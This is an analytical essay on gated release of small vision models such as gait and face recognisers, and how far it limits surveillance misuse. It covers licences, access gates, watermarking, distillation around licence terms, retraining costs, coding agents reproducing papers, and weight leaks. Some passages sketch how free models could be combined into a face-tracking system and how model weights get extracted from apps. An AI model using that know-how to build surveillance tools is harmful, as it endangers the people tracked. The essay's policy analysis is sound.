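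Military funding can also support work that few people would want to withhold. NATO sponsored research that uses drones to follow trained honeybees, which gather near buried explosives and so help locate landmines. An army could use the same technology to clear its path into enemy territory.

### Models anyone can download

An operator with some technical skill can assemble most of a surveillance system from free parts. The table lists widely used models and their licences. Many have newer versions, but the older ones are still useful.

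| Model | What it does | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | Detects people, vehicles and other objects | AGPL-3.0, or a paid commercial licence |
| YOLOX and RT-DETR | Same | Apache 2.0 |
| YuNet | Finds faces | MIT |
| SFace, OpenCV version | Computes face embeddings | Apache 2.0 |
| dlib face recogniser | Same | Public domain (CC0) |
| InsightFace models | Find faces and compute embeddings | Non-commercial research only |
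| CLIP | Matches pictures to text | MIT |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Answers questions about images | Apache 2.0 |
| SmolVLM | Same | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Same | Non-commercial research only |

The MIT and Apache licences let people use, change and sell the software for nearly any purpose, including surveillance, provided they keep the legal notices. Apache 2.0 is also explicitly irrevocable, so a developer who regrets a release cannot withdraw the rights of people who already have a copy.

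AGPL-3.0 requires anyone who distributes the software, or lets others use a modified version over a network, to share the source code on the same terms. This is inconvenient for a vendor that wants to keep its code secret, but the vendor can pay for a commercial licence instead. The AGPL hardly affects a police force or stalker using the software privately.

InsightFace is more restrictive. Its code has an MIT licence, but its trained models are licensed only for non-commercial research. To stay within the law, a vendor would have to negotiate a licence, train its own weights with the free code or use a different recogniser.

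YuNet could find the faces in each frame, SFace could compute the embeddings, and YOLO26 could track people whose faces were out of view. The operator would still need to connect the programs, choose a match threshold and obtain photographs for the watchlist. The system would probably be less accurate than NEC's at a distance or with a very large database, but the difference might not matter for a doorway and a short watchlist.

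Withholding a new person detector therefore denies operators little unless the detector is much better, smaller or faster than these models. Free substitutes are less complete for unusual tasks such as gait recognition.

### General models and the need for training data

Operators used to have to collect labeled examples and train a model on them whenever no existing model covered a task. General models that connect images with language can make this unnecessary.

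OpenAI researchers introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). They tested it on 515 images from 12 surveillance videos, without training it for the task. CLIP chose the right description of a scene from at least six options 91.8% of the time. When the options included a close alternative, such as a car park with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%. CLIP did little better than guessing when asked whether a small detail was present, such as a person standing in a corner.

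The group also tested whether CLIP could name celebrities, using only what it had learned from captioned pictures on the internet. It picked the right name from 100 options 59.2% of the time and from 1,000 options 43.3% of the time. CLIP was much less accurate than commercial products, but nobody had trained it to recognise faces.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, concluded that the model added little for common surveillance tasks because better specialised models were already freely available. It said CLIP could matter more for unusual tasks that had no suitable model or training data. OpenAI released the weights under the MIT licence, with a model card that declares surveillance and face recognition out of scope. The model card is only guidance, and the licence does not prohibit either use.

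Newer models partly overcome CLIP's weakness with small details. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", outlines every matching object in a video and follows each one. Anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download it. Meta reported that SAM 3 takes about 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, but this is a poor guide to its speed on a camera.

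Security companies now sell products based on vision-language models. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, cites a test of one such product by IPVM, a research firm that covers the surveillance industry. IPVM found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". Stanley also quotes researchers who warn that these models struggle with counting and spatial relationships, ignore parts of a request and describe things that are not in the picture. Both assessments predate the current generation of models, so they may understate what operators can do now.

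Small models such as Qwen2-VL-2B, which run on cheap boards, are weaker than the best server models. An operator could still use one to narrow a day of footage to a few dozen pictures for a person to check, as long as it didn't miss too many important ones.

To identify most passers-by, an operator with a general vision model still needs a database of named photographs and a face recogniser that can match them to the video. CLIP, a general model, could name celebrities, but that was because their names and pictures had appeared together in its training data.

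## How a gated release works and the case for it

A research group working on an unusual task such as gait recognition, where free substitutes are scarce, may share its model only with people it has vetted. The group must decide what to withhold, who may apply, what to check and what terms to set. It also needs a way to track copies and act on breaches after the download, when it has little control left.

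Huang and colleagues' detailed plan for releasing their gait recogniser is a useful test of what a gated release can do. They promise to license it for research only, require approval for each request, log usage and disclose breaches publicly. If anyone's identity turns out to be recoverable, they promise to send a notice within 48 hours and delete the data or models involved.

### Before the download

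A group can withhold the weights, the training code, the data or some combination. The weights matter most to someone who wants to run the model today. Huang and colleagues also restrict the data by releasing only silhouettes and skeletons. This hides faces, but the recogniser works from silhouettes, so the restriction protects the people in the recordings more than the people a camera might film later.

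The group does not control most of those recordings. Four of its five members helped create CCPG, one of the five collections it uses, which shows 200 people. Other researchers made the two collections with the most people: Gait3D, which shows 3,000 people filmed by 39 cameras in a supermarket, and GREW, which shows more than 26,000 filmed by 882 cameras. The group can therefore restrict access to its own weights but not to most of the material for training a rival model.

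A gate also needs a rule about who may apply. Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish models, lets a developer require people to fill in a form before they can download the files. The developer can review each request or have the site approve all of them automatically. Automatic approval keeps almost nobody out, but it gives the developer a list of the accounts that requested access. The site grants access to individual accounts, not to whole universities or companies, and the developer cannot see which colleagues a person later shares the files with.

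A reviewer can check that an email address belongs to a university, that the applicant has published related work and that the named supervisor exists. These checks stop careless impostors and people with no connection to research, but they can't establish how an applicant will later use the file. An applicant can write "gait analysis for rehabilitation" and build a tracking system. An honest applicant can finish the rehabilitation study and then take the file to a job at a security company. Huang and colleagues list this second problem, "function creep", among the risks of their own work.

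The terms have to define the forbidden use clearly enough for both sides to recognise a breach. Huang and colleagues forbid surveillance and require users to document either consent or "a clear legal mandate". Police forces can often cite a law that authorises their cameras, so the second option might admit the users that the ban seems to exclude. The researchers also prohibit "identity recovery", although identifying people is what a gait recogniser does. The phrase presumably means attaching real names to the anonymous walkers in the data, but the two sides could disagree about that.

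### After the download

After a download, the developer knows which account received the file, when, and in which version, but not whether anyone has opened it, because a model on someone else's computer sends no reports back.

Huang and colleagues do not explain what their usage log would contain. If they ran the model on their own server, they could record every request. If users run it themselves, the log can hold only downloads and whatever users choose to report. A developer could package the weights with a program that reports each run, but anyone with the weights can load them into different software. Encryption does not solve this on an ordinary computer, which has to decrypt the weights to use them.

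A developer can trace a leaked copy to its recipient by marking each copy differently. Suppose the developer assigns each recipient a different 20-bit number, which is enough for about a million people. For each bit, the developer picks 1,000 weights at secret positions and raises them slightly for a 1 or lowers them slightly for a 0. This changes 20,000 weights, or 0.03% of the 59.1 million in the gait recogniser. To read the number from a leaked copy, the developer subtracts the original weights and averages the differences in each group of 1,000. If the recipient has retrained the model a little, the resulting changes mostly cancel out, because averaging 1,000 independent errors shrinks them about 32 times (√1,000).

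Two recipients who compare their copies can find many of the marked weights and scramble them. The developer also has to obtain the leaked file to read the mark, which may never happen if the weights sit inside a locked camera or on a police server. The gait group's list of safeguards does not include marking.

Revocation blocks further downloads, and the developer can name the offender in public, as Huang and colleagues promise to do. But revocation doesn't remove existing copies, and withdrawn face data can stay in use for years. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a huge collection of celebrity photographs, in 2019. In 2026, *FunFace* still trained face recognisers on two collections derived from it, with 5.8 million and 5.1 million images. *FunFace* acknowledges the withdrawal, explains that the data was needed for a fair comparison with earlier work, and does not redistribute it.

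Their case is not unusual. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite MS-Celeb-1M or two other collections of faces and people. They found that withdrawn data remained available through copies and derived collections, and that researchers kept using it.

### From data agreements to the NeurIPS checklist

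Vision researchers gated data long before they considered gating models. Face and gait datasets contain recordings of real people, so the universities that assemble them often protect those people by asking applicants to sign an agreement that limits use to research. A gated model release uses the same kind of agreement to protect people who might be filmed later.

Conferences then gave authors a reason to think about misuse. NeurIPS began asking for a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. Authors now answer each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification.

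Under item 10, authors state whether they discuss harmful effects on society, and the guidelines give surveillance as an example. Authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use, but a generic method for training neural networks does not need such a warning. Authors who identify harms "could also discuss" ways of reducing them. Gated release is the first example listed, followed by defences against attacks and monitoring for misuse.

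Under item 11, which is stricter, authors should describe safeguards for any release with a high risk of misuse, such as usage guidelines, restrictions on access or safety filters. The examples of risky releases include language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet, but not gait recognisers or person detectors, so authors have to decide whether the item applies to these. According to the guidelines, many papers do not need safeguards, and authors are only expected to make a good-faith effort.

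The checklist's item on reproducibility also allows gated release. Authors may limit a model to registered users if other researchers still have some way to check the results. But authors can answer "yes" based only on a plan, and the checklist has no later step to confirm that the promised access became available.

### What six research groups did

Six groups that published in 2025 and 2026 named surveillance as a possible misuse of their work but made very different decisions about release. In one of these papers, *ReGraph*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) model how the brain separates what an object is from where it is. They trained the model to recognise hand actions, such as pushing something from left to right, and warn that others could use it for "invasive worker monitoring".

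| Work | What the model or method does | What outsiders get | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Identifies people by their walk | Code for everyone, by one account; access on request, by another | Licence, approval, revocation |
| *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* | Finds pictures of one particular object | Images and scripts, plus a promised online service | Licence, misuse policy, reporting form |
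| *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* | Finds people and their belongings in forests | Code, images and training settings | No trained model; blurred faces |
| Kang and colleagues | Recognises hand actions | Code and seven trained models | Only 33 kinds of action |
| *FunFace* | Recognises faces in poor images | Code and trained models | A statement of limits and intended use |
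| Berreby and colleagues | Understands images in general | Code and trained models | A request to consider social effects |

Only the first two groups promise a gate, and neither paper documents one in operation. Huang and colleagues do not state who would review requests, by what criteria, or where to send them. Their checklist also weakens the promise. Its line about open code still reads "if accepted", although this version is labeled as a NeurIPS 2025 paper. They also answer "not applicable" to the item on new assets because the paper "does not introduce new assets". If that is correct, they have no new assets to release through a gate.

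Another limit is that a research-only licence would bind outside applicants but would not by itself stop Watrix, a Chinese company that sells gait recognition, from using the same research in its own products. Three of the five authors list an affiliation with Watrix. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using gait recognition.

The image-retrieval group plans an online service for researchers who accept a user agreement, with automatic checks that block bulk searches for sensitive facilities. It also says its project page will include a form for reporting misuse. Such a form can work even if the group can't see what happens on users' computers, because other people can report the problems they notice. It is most useful for flaws in the data. The group estimates that fewer than 2% of its 750,000 images (fewer than 15,000) still show an unblurred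 face or other personal information, and it can remove these as people report them.

The same group's other protections depend more on users' goodwill. Its image-collection scripts include filters that block sensitive search words, but users can delete them. The retrieval method needs no training and works with CLIP, which anyone can download, so the group has no new weights to withhold. The group concedes that "a determined adversary could ignore license terms" and says it aims to exercise every reasonable control.

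The search-and-rescue group cites the absence of a trained model as a safeguard. Its training looks easy to repeat, though, even if releasing no model sounds stricter than gating one. The group started from four public detectors, trained each for one pass through the data on a single graphics card, and published the settings and 31,897 images. The original detectors were already fairly good at finding people. On a scale from 0 to 100, training raised their scores for people by 1 to 11 points and their average scores for belongings such as hats and bags by 25 to 45. Someone who wanted to watch people in a forest therefore loses little by not having the trained versions. Under the heading "prohibited uses", the group writes only that it discourages surveillance, and the standard Creative Commons licence on its images does not forbid it.

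Kang and colleagues limit what the model can do rather than who may have it. A model that recognizes only 33 hand actions is a poor surveillance tool. However, the release contains the same seven models that the paper evaluates, so the limit reflects the scope of the research more than a decision to withhold something. Anyone with videos of other actions can also still use the method to train a model on them. Training the main version took about 50 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

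*FunFace* takes the opposite view, counting the release of code and trained models as a way to reduce risk because it lets others inspect and reproduce the work. It describes its measures as in line with "controlled access to research materials", although the only material it controls is the withdrawn celebrity data.

Their method also helps most where faces are hardest to recognize, as in pictures from distant cameras. On clean photographs it is about as accurate as the older AdaFace method. On SurvFace, a collection of faces from surveillance footage, it confirms 16.2% of true matches at a threshold that accepts 1% of false ones, compared with 10.4% for AdaFace. Both figures are low, but the relative improvement is large, at about 56%.

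Berreby and colleagues answer "not applicable" to the question about safeguards because they say the work poses no direct risk of misuse. This is defensible for a general vision model, since its developers cannot predict most of its uses and a gate would mainly screen people who want to segment landscapes or classify animals. But Berreby and colleagues also expect "nearly all" such models to be candidates for surveillance products. Their only response is to invite later developers to think about it, which passes the responsibility to whoever adapts the model, and that person can pass it on in the same way.

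### Licences that forbid particular uses

A behavioural-use licence lets people copy and change a model but forbids certain uses. It needs no screening, so it takes the developer almost no effort to run. The most familiar examples are the Responsible AI Licences, which list banned uses and require anyone who passes the model on to include the same list.

Meta's licence for DINOv3, a family of general image models, is similar. It allows commercial use but forbids military uses, espionage, nuclear applications and the development of illegal weapons, and it requires users to obey privacy law. If Meta finds a breach, it can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the files. Meta also gates the weights behind a form that collects details such as the applicant's name, country and affiliation. Neither the licence nor the form directly addresses mass surveillance. The licence does not mention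 face recognition or the monitoring of public places, so a city could use DINOv3 to follow pedestrians and still comply wherever local law allowed the practice.

The licence also requires people who distribute a derivative work to keep Meta's terms, but it may not cover models trained to imitate DINOv3. Berreby and colleagues used a DINOv3 model as a teacher and trained their own model, from random starting weights, to reproduce the teacher's description of 13.2 million images. The training took 166 hours, about a week, on one data-centre graphics card. They credit the teacher and name its licence, but release their own model under the MIT licence, which has no behavioural terms. The law has not settled whether a student trained this way counts as a derivative work. If it does not, developers can use this method to avoid Meta's restrictions without breaching the licence.

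Terms also disappear for more ordinary reasons. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a 2025 study by James Jewitt and colleagues, compared the licences of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face with those of 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms and applied a permissive licence. Many may not have read the original licence. People who then download the application see no ban and have no reason to suspect one.

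That study measured whether developers passed on the licence terms, but it could not measure whether users obeyed them. Checking that would require monitoring what thousands of people do with their copies, and the licences are hard to enforce for the same reason.

### Friction

There are four arguments for a gate, and a gate could be worthwhile even if only one of them is right. The simplest is that extra effort deters people. Someone mildly curious about tracking a neighbour might download a ready-made model but would not invent a research project, wait two weeks and sign an agreement.

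How much effort a gate really adds depends on the easiest way around it. Let g be the effort of getting through the gate, honestly or not, s the effort or lost quality involved in using a substitute, and r the effort of rebuilding the model. The gate then adds:

extra cost = min(g, s, r)

If running the model without a gate would take a user effort c, the gate deters only people for whom the surveillance is worth more effort than c but less than c + min(g, s, r). For example, if approval takes two weeks but a free face recogniser would do the job after an extra hour of setup, the gate adds only an hour. A stricter form or a slower reviewer would raise g but would not add to that hour.

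The best large-scale evidence that friction reduces misuse comes from image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to produce fake pictures of particular people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since late 2022. That demand suggests that many people will misuse a model when somebody else has done the work. It does not show how many would have given up if access had been gated. The models were also ready to use, whereas a research group's weights usually need some programming first.

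This argument works best for private individuals and hardly applies to national agencies.

### Time for the law to catch up

A gate can also delay misuse until legislators have acted, but only until someone publishes a comparable model. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of gait recognition methods, the best method published in 2023 ranked the right person first in 66.3% of searches on the Gait3D dataset. A different group's method reached 75.4% a year later, so withholding the 2023 model would have delayed misuse by about a year.

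Laws take longer than a one-year delay in release. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the first bans, including limits on live face recognition by police, took effect in February 2025. A one-year delay could still matter if it fell in the final months of a debate, or if many groups withheld their work at once. Research groups rarely plan for such timing, and none of the six ties its release to a date or a pending law.

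The length of the delay also varies with the task. Huang and colleagues' model beats the best earlier method in their comparison by only 0.9 percentage points on Gait3D. It beats the best earlier method by more than ten points (64.0% against 53.4%) on people in the SUSTech1K collection who have changed their clothes. A gate would hold back a real advantage on that task, at least until the next paper comes out.

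### Norms

Refusing to post code and weights online might influence other researchers even if it stops no surveillance operator. When a respected group treats its work as too risky to post, students and reviewers learn that considering this risk is normal. The NeurIPS checklist spreads the same idea because every author has to answer a question about it.

There is some evidence that norms of this kind influence researchers, though mostly in what they write. After MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, the *FunFace* developers evidently felt they had to justify using data derived from it, but they still used it. All six groups mention surveillance, but three offer trained models with no gate, so more of them name the risk than act on it. Six papers are too few to measure how common either practice is.

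Joseph Redmon, who created the YOLO detectors, went much further than gating a release. He announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military applications and the threat to privacy. Other developers released YOLOv4 two months later, and the family has since reached YOLO26. His decision became well known and probably made some researchers think about these harms, but it did not slow the detectors' development. To do that, a norm has to persuade most of the people able to do the work, including those whose employers sell it.

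### Someone to hold responsible

The last argument for gating is that a signed agreement turns an applicant's stated purpose into a promise. A screener can't see how the model is used later, but someone who breaks the agreement can be held to account. The agreement also gives the developer stronger legal ground than a licence file alone. Many software licences rely on copyright, which may not cover weights because a computer calculates them. A contract binds the people who sign it whether or not copyright applies, but it doesn't bind someone who receives the file from a signatory.

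The threat of being held responsible deters a user in proportion to the chance of discovery, the chance that the developer then acts, and the penalty. The chance of discovery is usually the smallest of the three. Outsiders can sometimes find out which model a product contains, as when an analyst traced the recogniser in Meta's NameTag software to SFace. But nobody outside a police force can inspect the software on its servers, and outsiders can learn even less from a battery-powered camera in a hedge. In such cases, discovery depends on a whistleblower, a leaked contract or a court case.

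The penalties for breaking an agreement also vary. A university researcher risks a job, future access to data and the goodwill of colleagues, while an agency acting under its own legal powers may lose nothing and a stalker can sign with a false name. Agreements therefore deter established researchers most, who are the easiest applicants to check and probably the least likely to build a surveillance system. Agreements could still prevent some harm, because they give researchers a reason to refuse when a company or police force asks for a copy.

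## How a withheld model is rebuilt or copied

An operator who cannot get a model from its developer can train an equivalent from the published paper or get the weights from someone who has them. Training an equivalent takes skill, data and computing time, while copying the weights takes almost no effort once one recipient has shared them.

### The cost of retraining a small model

Wilson trained the model on an RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming graphics card. The card draws at most about 285 watts, so a two-to-three-hour run uses around 0.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs well under a dollar.

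The whole project took about 150 hours on the same card, because Wilson compared seven methods, repeated most of them from several random starting points and ran trials that the paper leaves out. Anyone who follows the final method can skip those experiments and needs less than 2% of the computing time. The paper lists the training settings, and its supplement contains the code. Accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across Wilson's repeat runs, so a rebuilt model would almost certainly be as good as the original.

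Keeping the training recipe secret as well would have achieved little. SEED, a distillation method from 2021, trained the same small network to 61.7% accuracy, one percentage point below Wilson's result. Both methods depend on Meta's public DINO model as the teacher, and methods with neither a teacher nor labels did much worse. Meta's release of DINO therefore helped people build such models far more than Wilson's release could.

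Wilson, who decided against restricting access to the model despite the risk of covert monitoring, suggests auditing devices after deployment, documenting the model's intended use and training only on licensed academic data. None of these measures would stop someone from monitoring people with a hidden camera. Still, the low cost of rebuilding a withheld model is a good reason not to restrict access, and a better one than those Wilson gives.

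### Face and gait data

Wilson's method needs no labels, but a face recogniser usually learns from many photographs of each of thousands of people, labelled to identify which photographs show the same person. Someone with a paper that fully describes a face recogniser may therefore still have no data to train a copy on.

Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, which contained about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, but in October 2026, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) still used a cleaned-up version of it, MS1MV2, in *How Private is Private?*. They also used MegaFace, which the University of Washington has stopped distributing. These and two other collections gave them about 69.55 million images of 3.12 million people, or 22 per person.

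To help protect privacy, the group compared methods of altering a face so that software can no longer recognise it. It needed a varied set of faces for the test, and kept 99,928 images of 2,069 people after removing duplicates and poor pictures and balancing the demographic groups. It is releasing these images as a new collection, so some of the withdrawn photographs may start to circulate again under another name.

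Wei and colleagues may have had their copies for years, so their paper does not show how easily a newcomer could get one. The earlier study of nearly 1,000 papers is better evidence, since it found that withdrawn face data was still available through copies and derived collections. A company that fears lawsuits might avoid these files, but a stalker or a secretive agency has less reason to.

Gait data are harder to replace than face data. GREW, the largest gait collection that Huang and colleagues used, shows less than a hundredth as many people as the pooled face data. Someone who wanted to rebuild their recogniser would probably have to apply to the universities that hold the recordings, so how well the group's access controls work depends partly on how carefully those universities screen applicants. The controls would not stop a city that already films its residents from making its own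 collection, although the city would have to work out which recordings show the same person.

### Coding agents and missing code

Rebuilding a model without its code used to require a programmer who knew the field. AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, could remove that requirement.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, an agent had to reproduce one result within a set tolerance, using the paper, whatever its authors had released and a fixed amount of computing time. A separate language model then checked the logs to make sure the agent had produced the number rather than copied it from the paper.

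| What the authors had released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, succeeded with 14, 9 and 4 papers in these groups. The drop from 14 to 9 could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 4 probably isn't. Code therefore seems to matter more than weights for rebuilding a model. A team that restricts access to its weights but publishes its training code, as Huang and colleagues may intend to do, gives rebuilders most of what they need.

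An attempt cost $12 on average, and each success cost $66 once the failures are included. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so the agents usually stopped for reasons other than running out of it. Their most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. A person with some knowledge of the field could catch many of these mistakes.

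The success rates probably understate what an operator could do. An attempt succeeded only if it matched the published number, but a surveillance system can be useful with a model that is a few points worse. When only the weights were missing, the two best agents got at least a partial result on about two-thirds of the papers. The group also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. The agents did worst on the papers that needed the most computing, with one success in 48 attempts, compared with about one in five in the other categories, and small vision models need relatively little computing.

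The rates are too optimistic in one respect, though, because Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers whose essential data required a sign-up form or special permission. They would have excluded a gait recogniser trained on such data, so their results apply only where a rebuilder can get the data.

Stronger agents have struggled in other fields. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested ten agent setups, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on reproducing 93 experiments in areas such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The best setup fully reproduced 13. Many of the experiments required specialised scientific simulators, so the results are a poor guide to how well the same agents would reproduce an image recogniser built with ordinary machine-learning tools.

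Results in this area also go out of date quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test from early 2025 in which the best agent scored 27% at replicating machine-learning papers, compared with 41% for human experts. It warns against using such scores to judge newer models. On another test, based on machine-learning competitions, the top result rose from 17% to 64% in the 16 months to February 2026.

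People can also do this work without the original code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers that way. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 conference papers in 19 days in summer 2026. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. Participants chose which papers to examine, so those papers may have been easier to reproduce than average. Hugging Face drew them with $4,000 in prizes, plus computing credits for 750 people.

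*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) asked two AI agents to reproduce a 2014 social science study. Both could reliably recover the study's conclusions from the description of its methods. Without the original code, one matched at most 1% of the exact figures and the other at most 40%, but both matched essentially all of them with it. This is only one experiment, from a distant field, but an operator who wants a working model likewise doesn't need to match the original's exact figures.

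### Redmon and the YOLO detectors

Joseph Redmon, a leading developer, stopped working on computer vision in February 2020, writing that the ethical problems "became impossible to ignore". In the paper on YOLOv3, his last version, he had already mocked the idea that the technology was in good hands, pointing to the collection of personal data and to military funding (The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* quotes the passage).

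Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the debate that followed. Redmon argued that face recognition would not exist if enough researchers thought about its risks. Kevin Zakka, a Stanford student, replied that Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness instead of leaving it.

Two months later, Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020) presented YOLOv4, a detector that was 10% more accurate and 12% faster than Redmon's. They published the code and designed the detector so that anyone with one gaming graphics card could train it. The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 the same year, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan later developed YOLOv6.

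*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, updated September 2026) reports that the family has now reached YOLO27. In preliminary tests, the smallest version of YOLO27 scored 42.3 out of 100 on COCO, a standard detection test. YOLOv4, a detector for powerful graphics cards, scored 43.5 at full size. In six years, other people roughly matched that accuracy with a model intended for much weaker hardware.

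Redmon published his code and weights before leaving, and his successors built on them. His case therefore shows what happens when one person quits, but not how long outsiders would have needed to rebuild YOLOv3 if he had kept it secret. It suggests that no single developer can hold back progress on a task as popular as person detection. One refusal might matter more in a field with only a few capable groups.

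A commercial dispute from the same period comes closer to a test of withholding a small vision model. Redmon had also worked on XNOR-Net, a method for making vision models extremely compact, which led to the company Xnor.ai. Its person detector ran inside cheap home cameras made by Wyze. Xnor.ai ended the contract in late 2019, shortly before Apple bought the company, and Wyze had to remove the feature. Wyze brought person detection back later in 2020, but ran it on its servers. Losing the model only interrupted person detection for several months and, for a time, deprived Wyze of the advantages of on-device analysis.

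### GPT-2

OpenAI tested a more deliberate delay with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it released the smallest of four versions immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

In August 2019, before the last stage of OpenAI's release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published a model the same size as the withheld one that performed similarly on most of their tests. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling did much of the work. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar public model, and used about $50,000 of cloud computing provided by Google. OpenAI had not released its training data or fully explained how it had cleaned them, so the students collected web pages again by following links from the discussion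 site Reddit. They tried several times to get the missing details from OpenAI, without success.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2, but decided not to publish the result after talking to other researchers. An appeal to caution persuaded him but failed with another group, and one group is enough to end a delay by making the model available to everyone.

By November, OpenAI had drawn a similar conclusion. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could replicate the model anyway. They expected the staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources. They found little evidence that anyone was planning to misuse GPT-2, so it is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

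A small vision model is much cheaper to rebuild than GPT-2 was. Two students replicated GPT-2 within six months despite a $50,000 cost barrier, so needing a few hours on a gaming card will stop almost nobody with the right skills and data. But GPT-2 was famous, and replicating it brought attention. A model that recognises people by their walk might go unrebuilt for years because few outsiders care to try. GPT-2's training text was also available on the open web, unlike most gait recordings.

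The cost of training a given model also falls over time. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 and that a slightly better model now takes three hours and $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If vision models followed the same trend, a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). Restrictions that rely on training being expensive therefore weaken over time, even without an attack.

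### Leaks from a screened group

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process. It asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the ones people had downloaded. Within weeks, programmers had quantised the smallest version to 4 bits per weight and got it running on laptops and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi. In July, Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for most commercial uses.

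Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked in a similar way in 2022. Its developer, Stability AI, first let people use the model on a server and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The number of recipients makes a large difference. If each has an independent chance p of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is:

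1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with 4 recipients, 63% with 100 and over 99.99% with 1,000. Better screening lowers the risk per recipient, but a popular model can attract so many applicants that even careful screening isn't enough. At 0.1% per recipient, the chance of a leak with 1,000 recipients is still 63%.

Before fully releasing GPT-2, OpenAI shared it with only four partner organisations, after lengthy negotiations over legal terms. No leak from them came to light, but Solaiman and colleagues noted that adding partners would increase the risk of hacks and leaks. Others were still able to rebuild GPT-2, whereas LLaMA's weights leaked before anyone needed to rebuild them.

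A small vision model would be easier to pass on. The four LLaMA models together took up more than 200 gigabytes, while the gait recogniser's 59.1 million weights would take up about 236 megabytes at 32 bits each, roughly a thousandth as much. But fewer people would want it, so a recipient would have less reason to leak it. Low demand would also make a leak harder for the developer to discover. LLaMA's leak made the news within days, but a gait recogniser could pass between two security companies without anyone else noticing.

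### Weights inside products

A company that sells an on-device product gives every buyer the weights, though usually in a form that is awkward to extract. Phone apps provide the best evidence on how well developers protect them. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 41% of these, the developers had not protected the models, so anyone could copy them from the app's installation file.

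The researchers also used fairly simple methods to extract models from 66% of the protected apps they attacked. If that rate held for all the protected apps, about 80% of the total would be vulnerable, including the 41% that had no protection (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66 = 0.80). Most of the extracted models were commercial products, for tasks such as recognising faces and reading identity cards. In an earlier survey, published in 2019, Mengwei Xu and colleagues found that developers had encrypted only about a fifth of the models in the apps they examined.

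Both surveys are several years old, and developers may have become more careful since. But large companies still leave valuable models where outsiders can get them, as Meta did with the three NameTag models that Buchodi examined in 2026.

A manufacturer can make extraction much harder by using a chip that keeps the weights in locked memory and decrypts them only internally, but this limits the manufacturer's choice of hardware and may slow the model down. A camera's owner can take as long as they like to attack it, and needs to succeed only once to get a file that works elsewhere. Even if the weights stay secret, the owner of a device that outputs embeddings or labels can use those outputs to train a copy by distillation. Berreby and colleagues distilled a general image model in only a week on one graphics card, although they had full access to the original model.

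The same problem affects approved recipients of a gated model. Suppose a developer gives a person detector to a wildlife charity, which installs it in 500 cameras in a forest to catch poachers. The developer screened only the charity, but a poacher who steals one of the cameras also has a copy of the model. The developer could forbid the charity from installing the model outside its offices, which would keep the weights safer but prevent the use that justified making the model small.

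### Conditions for an effective gate

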